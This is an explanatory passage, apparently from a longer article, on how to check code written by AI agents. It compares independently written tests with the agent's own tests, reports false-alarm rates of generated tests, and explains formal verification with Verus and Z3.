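Most users don't have a hidden test suite, but they can have another agent write tests from the specification without seeing the code. Sion and April compared such tests with the programmer agent's own tests on three small web services containing 46 inserted bugs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the programs. The separate tester began in a new conversation with only the specification, then added tests after reading the code.

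The original agent's tests caught 85.1% of the inserted bugs, and the separate tester's caught 95.4%, with the same model in both roles. One bug tied the keys that stop a repeated payment request from charging a user twice to a single login session instead of to the user. The original agent had written this part correctly but never tested it, so its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it.

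GPT-5.5 as a separate tester caught only 85.1%, no more than the original agent. Starting a new conversation helped more than using a different company's model, but the comparison used only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just have been the weaker tester.

All of the original agent's programs were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether separately written tests catch an agent's own misreadings. Such tests might miss a misreading if they share it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports that 34 partly correct programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same flawed approach.

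Separate tests also cause false alarms. In Sion and April's experiment, between 0.7% and 2.3% of them specified the wrong expected result, usually on a point the specification left open. Because each program faced many tests, these errors would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases with the most thorough tester. The researchers' software also ran some tests incorrectly, which caused more false alarms, and the researchers noticed only after a programmer agent objected.

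Wrong tests are much more common on real bug reports. *REAgent* (2026) counts a generated test script as correct if it reproduces the reported bug, passes once the official fix is in place, and contains no regression tests that fail before or after the fix. By this standard, 13% of scripts were correct when a model was simply asked for tests, and 23–46% were correct with the paper's more elaborate method. Even these imperfect tests helped agents resolve more issues, so a test can be useful to an agent even if it isn't reliable enough to settle whether the code works.

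### Proof for every input

A test checks a program on one input at a time. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that the program meets its specification for every allowed input. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks formal verifiers as the strongest kind of check and a model's unaided self-assessment as the weakest.

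Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, describe how this works in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. One of their examples is a function that replaces the last element of a list with the contents of a second list. The program has three parts:

1. The code itself, which copies elements in two loops.
2. The specification. Its precondition is that the first list isn't empty. Its postcondition is that the result equals the first list without its last element, followed by the second list.
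3. Hints for the proof, such as a statement that after i steps of the first loop, the result contains the first i elements of the first list.

Verus translates all of this into logical formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the code always satisfies the specification, so nobody has to choose test inputs. Z3's proof for this short function is 10,003 lines long.

A model can write the hints, and a bad hint is much less dangerous than a bad test. If the hints are wrong or incomplete, the verifier rejects the proof, even if the code is correct. The model can then try again without any risk that the verifier will accept a false proof.

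Models still have trouble completing proofs about programs. Xie and Wang removed steps from complete proofs to make 1,988 exercises, which they gave to ten models. The models often filled small gaps when most of the surrounding proof remained, but they did much worse when a moderate amount was missing, especially on steps that depend on how the program's variables change.

Even a complete proof shows only that the code meets the written specification. If a sorting function's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In the computer game's calendar, an agent that misread the request could write the Gregorian rule as the postcondition, and Verus would then verify that the wrong line satisfies it for every year.

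Sion and April use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what the specification contains, and argue that verification alone can't close it. Someone who knows what the user meant has to read the specification, which is often easier than reading the code because a specification can leave out how the program does its work. In their experiment, the separate tester also asked about details the specification left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid, which the original agent never asked.
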